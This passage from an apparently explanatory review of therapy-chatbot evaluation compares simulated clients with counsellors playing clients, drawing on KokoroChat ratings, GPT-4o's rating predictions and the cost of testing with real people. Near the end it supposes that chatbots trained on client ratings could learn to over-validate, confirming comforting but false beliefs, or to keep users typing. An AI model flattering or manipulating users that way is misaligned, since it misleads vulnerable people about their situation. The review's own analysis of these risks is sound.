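| Sharing experience | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| Informativeness | 1.92 | 1.47 |

Both kinds of rater gave lower marks on every quality, and the humans' marks fell further on all but one. The ranking of the chatbots also changed. Chatbots kept apologising to resistant clients and kept asking quiet ones questions. Marks for suggestions and informativeness fell more than those for comforting, so agreeable clients seem to have inflated the marks for practical help even more than those for warmth.

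The human raters could also have blamed a chatbot for a conversation that nobody could have rescued, so some of the fall may reflect harder clients instead of poorer counselling. People who post on Reddit also aren't typical of people in therapy. Heo and colleagues found that clients in spoken counselling sessions talked at greater length than Reddit posters but revealed less about themselves. Making a client more realistic solves only part of the problem, since observers gave all these marks.

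### Counsellors in the client's chair

Clients played by people fall between simulated clients and real ones. *KokoroChat* (Qi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,589 text conversations, most about an hour long, from a Japanese training platform where counsellors and trainees played both counsellor and client. Over a third of the 480 participants were professionals. After each session, the person playing the client rated it on 20 items from 0 to 5, including "felt heard and understood", "felt respected" and "offered actionable suggestions". The total averaged 64 out of 100.

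These clients can be bored, touched or irritated by what the counsellor writes, even though the problem they describe isn't their own. As trained counsellors, they may also notice technique that an ordinary client would miss. The platform shows each rating to the counsellor straight away, which might encourage them to rate a colleague kindly.

Qi and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict the client's ratings from the finished conversation. GPT-4o matched the exact rating only 31 per cent of the time and came within one point 75 per cent of the time, with an average error of about one point. A much smaller model trained on the ratings did somewhat better, with 35 per cent exact and 84 per cent within one point.

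Exact agreement on a six-point item is a strict test, and some clients may give higher scores than others. Still, these figures are a reason for caution about CARE-Bench and *Ψ-Arena*, which both rely on GPT-4o to supply the client's opinion. A client's rating may depend partly on things that are not in the transcript.

The ratings also affected training less than one might expect. The researchers trained one model on highly rated conversations and another on poorly rated ones, and five professional counsellors compared 100 pairs of replies. The counsellors preferred the first model's reply in 31 cases and the second's in 29, and the rest were ties. This result is no better than chance, though the paper treats it as a win for the highly rated data. The same counsellors preferred replies by top-rated human counsellors in 52 cases and GPT-4o's in 29, so they could see real differences in quality.

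A later project, *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026), has translated the collection for use in other languages.

### What clients know and what they like

Real clients know what they left out of their messages, and they can also react in ways the test's designers didn't expect. A simulated client follows the persona and rules in its instructions, so if developers never imagined that a carer might tire of practical tips, their simulated carers may never complain about them.

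But clients don't always separate being understood from other things they enjoyed. In KokoroChat, ratings for feeling heard and understood correlated strongly with ratings for respect, satisfaction and the value of the conversation. This may be another halo effect, or these experiences may contribute to one another.

The total score also rose with the amount the client wrote (a rank correlation of 0.42). Qi and colleagues suggest that clients who express themselves more feel better heard. Clients might equally write more because the session is already going well, or because they are talkative and enjoy such conversations. Rewarding a chatbot for longer client messages could train it to keep people typing.

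*Beyond Reflection* (2026) analysed the same sessions, using a language model to label all 306,495 counsellor messages by strategy, such as reflecting, suggesting or asking an open question. It found that affirmation was a promising marker of sessions that clients rated highly. The link may be genuine, because good counsellors do affirm their clients, but a chatbot trained on such ratings could also learn to over-validate. For example, the man who believed that his colleagues were glad he had gone might have given his highest rating to the reply that confirmed his belief.

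Clients are therefore the best source on whether they felt understood, but a poor one on whether a comforting belief is true or a plan will work. Some of this becomes clear only after the session, since a client may leave delighted and do nothing differently, or leave annoyed by a question that she is still thinking about days later.

### The price of asking real people

Paying clients for a modest comparison would not cost much. At the $13.78 an hour that Zhu and colleagues paid their raters, 100 hour-long sessions with each of eight models would cost about $11,000. Recruiting people, checking that they are well enough to take part and having clinicians on call would add a good deal more. Using clients to train a model could cost much more, because training may take many thousands of conversations, and developers will want to repeat them whenever they change something.

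Real clients also make it harder to compare chatbots. A simulated client can bring the same problem to eight chatbots with no memory of the earlier sessions. A real client will tell the story differently the second time, and may have started to feel better. Researchers must therefore randomly assign different people to different chatbots, and recruit enough of them for individual differences to average out.

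Testing with real clients also risks exposing distressed people to poor chatbots, which is why *TherapyGym* uses simulated clients. KokoroChat avoids much of this risk by forbidding participants to discuss their own lives, but that removes the personal stake that makes felt empathy matter. *PsychePass* cites logistical and ethical obstacles to large-scale testing with real clients, and suggests adding smaller qualitative studies with them. But it also ran sessions with about 200 people over a month, so testing on that scale is possible.

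Simulated clients can at least expose a chatbot that misses crises before anyone vulnerable talks to it. But when a company releases a chatbot after testing it only on simulations, its users become the test subjects, usually without a clinician watching and without anyone asking them afterwards whether they felt understood.
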